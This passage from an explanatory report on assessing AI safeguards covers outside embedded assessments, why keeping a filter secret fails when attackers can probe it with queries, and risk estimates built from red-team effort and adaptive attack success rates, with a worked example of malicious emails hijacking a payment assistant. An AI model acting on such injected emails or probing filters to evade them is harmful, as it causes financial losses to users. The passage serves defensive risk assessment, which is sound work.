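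OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement of this kind. Four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing findings.

Secrecy is also less useful for a product that anyone can buy. An attacker can send it thousands of texts and learn what the filter blocks. Carlini and colleagues count something as secret only if nobody can extract it with queries, so the filter's behavior does not qualify. A developer who relies on secrecy anyway should list it among the claim's assumptions, because the claim will need to be tested again if the design leaks.

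### Estimating risk

Before releasing a product, a company needs an estimate of how much harm to expect, but it rarely needs a guarantee that there will be none. Banks accept some fraud, and an assistant that saves its users a lot of time may be worth releasing even if an attack occasionally succeeds.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how test results could feed into a risk estimate. In its example, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack an assistant's safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and enters that effort into a quantitative risk model. Effort is more useful than an ASR for this purpose because it bears on how many people would have the time and skill to succeed.

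A loss estimate based only on a static ASR can be far too low. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious emails a month to users of a payment assistant, 0.5% of them work, and each success costs $200. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. If someone finds a text that works half the time, the loss rises to $100,000, and other attackers will probably copy it and send more emails. An increase that large in the success rate is realistic, since the rate for Claude Opus 5 in coding rose even more when Gray Swan used a stronger attacker. A company should calculate its losses at the rate from its strongest adaptive test as well as at the static rate.

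Design guarantees can make these estimates more reliable. If the payment service in the example limits the assistant to 50 dollars per user per month, 1,000 targeted users can together lose at most 50,000 dollars a month, however good the attacks become. The company can then decide whether it could bear that loss without having to predict how often attacks will succeed.
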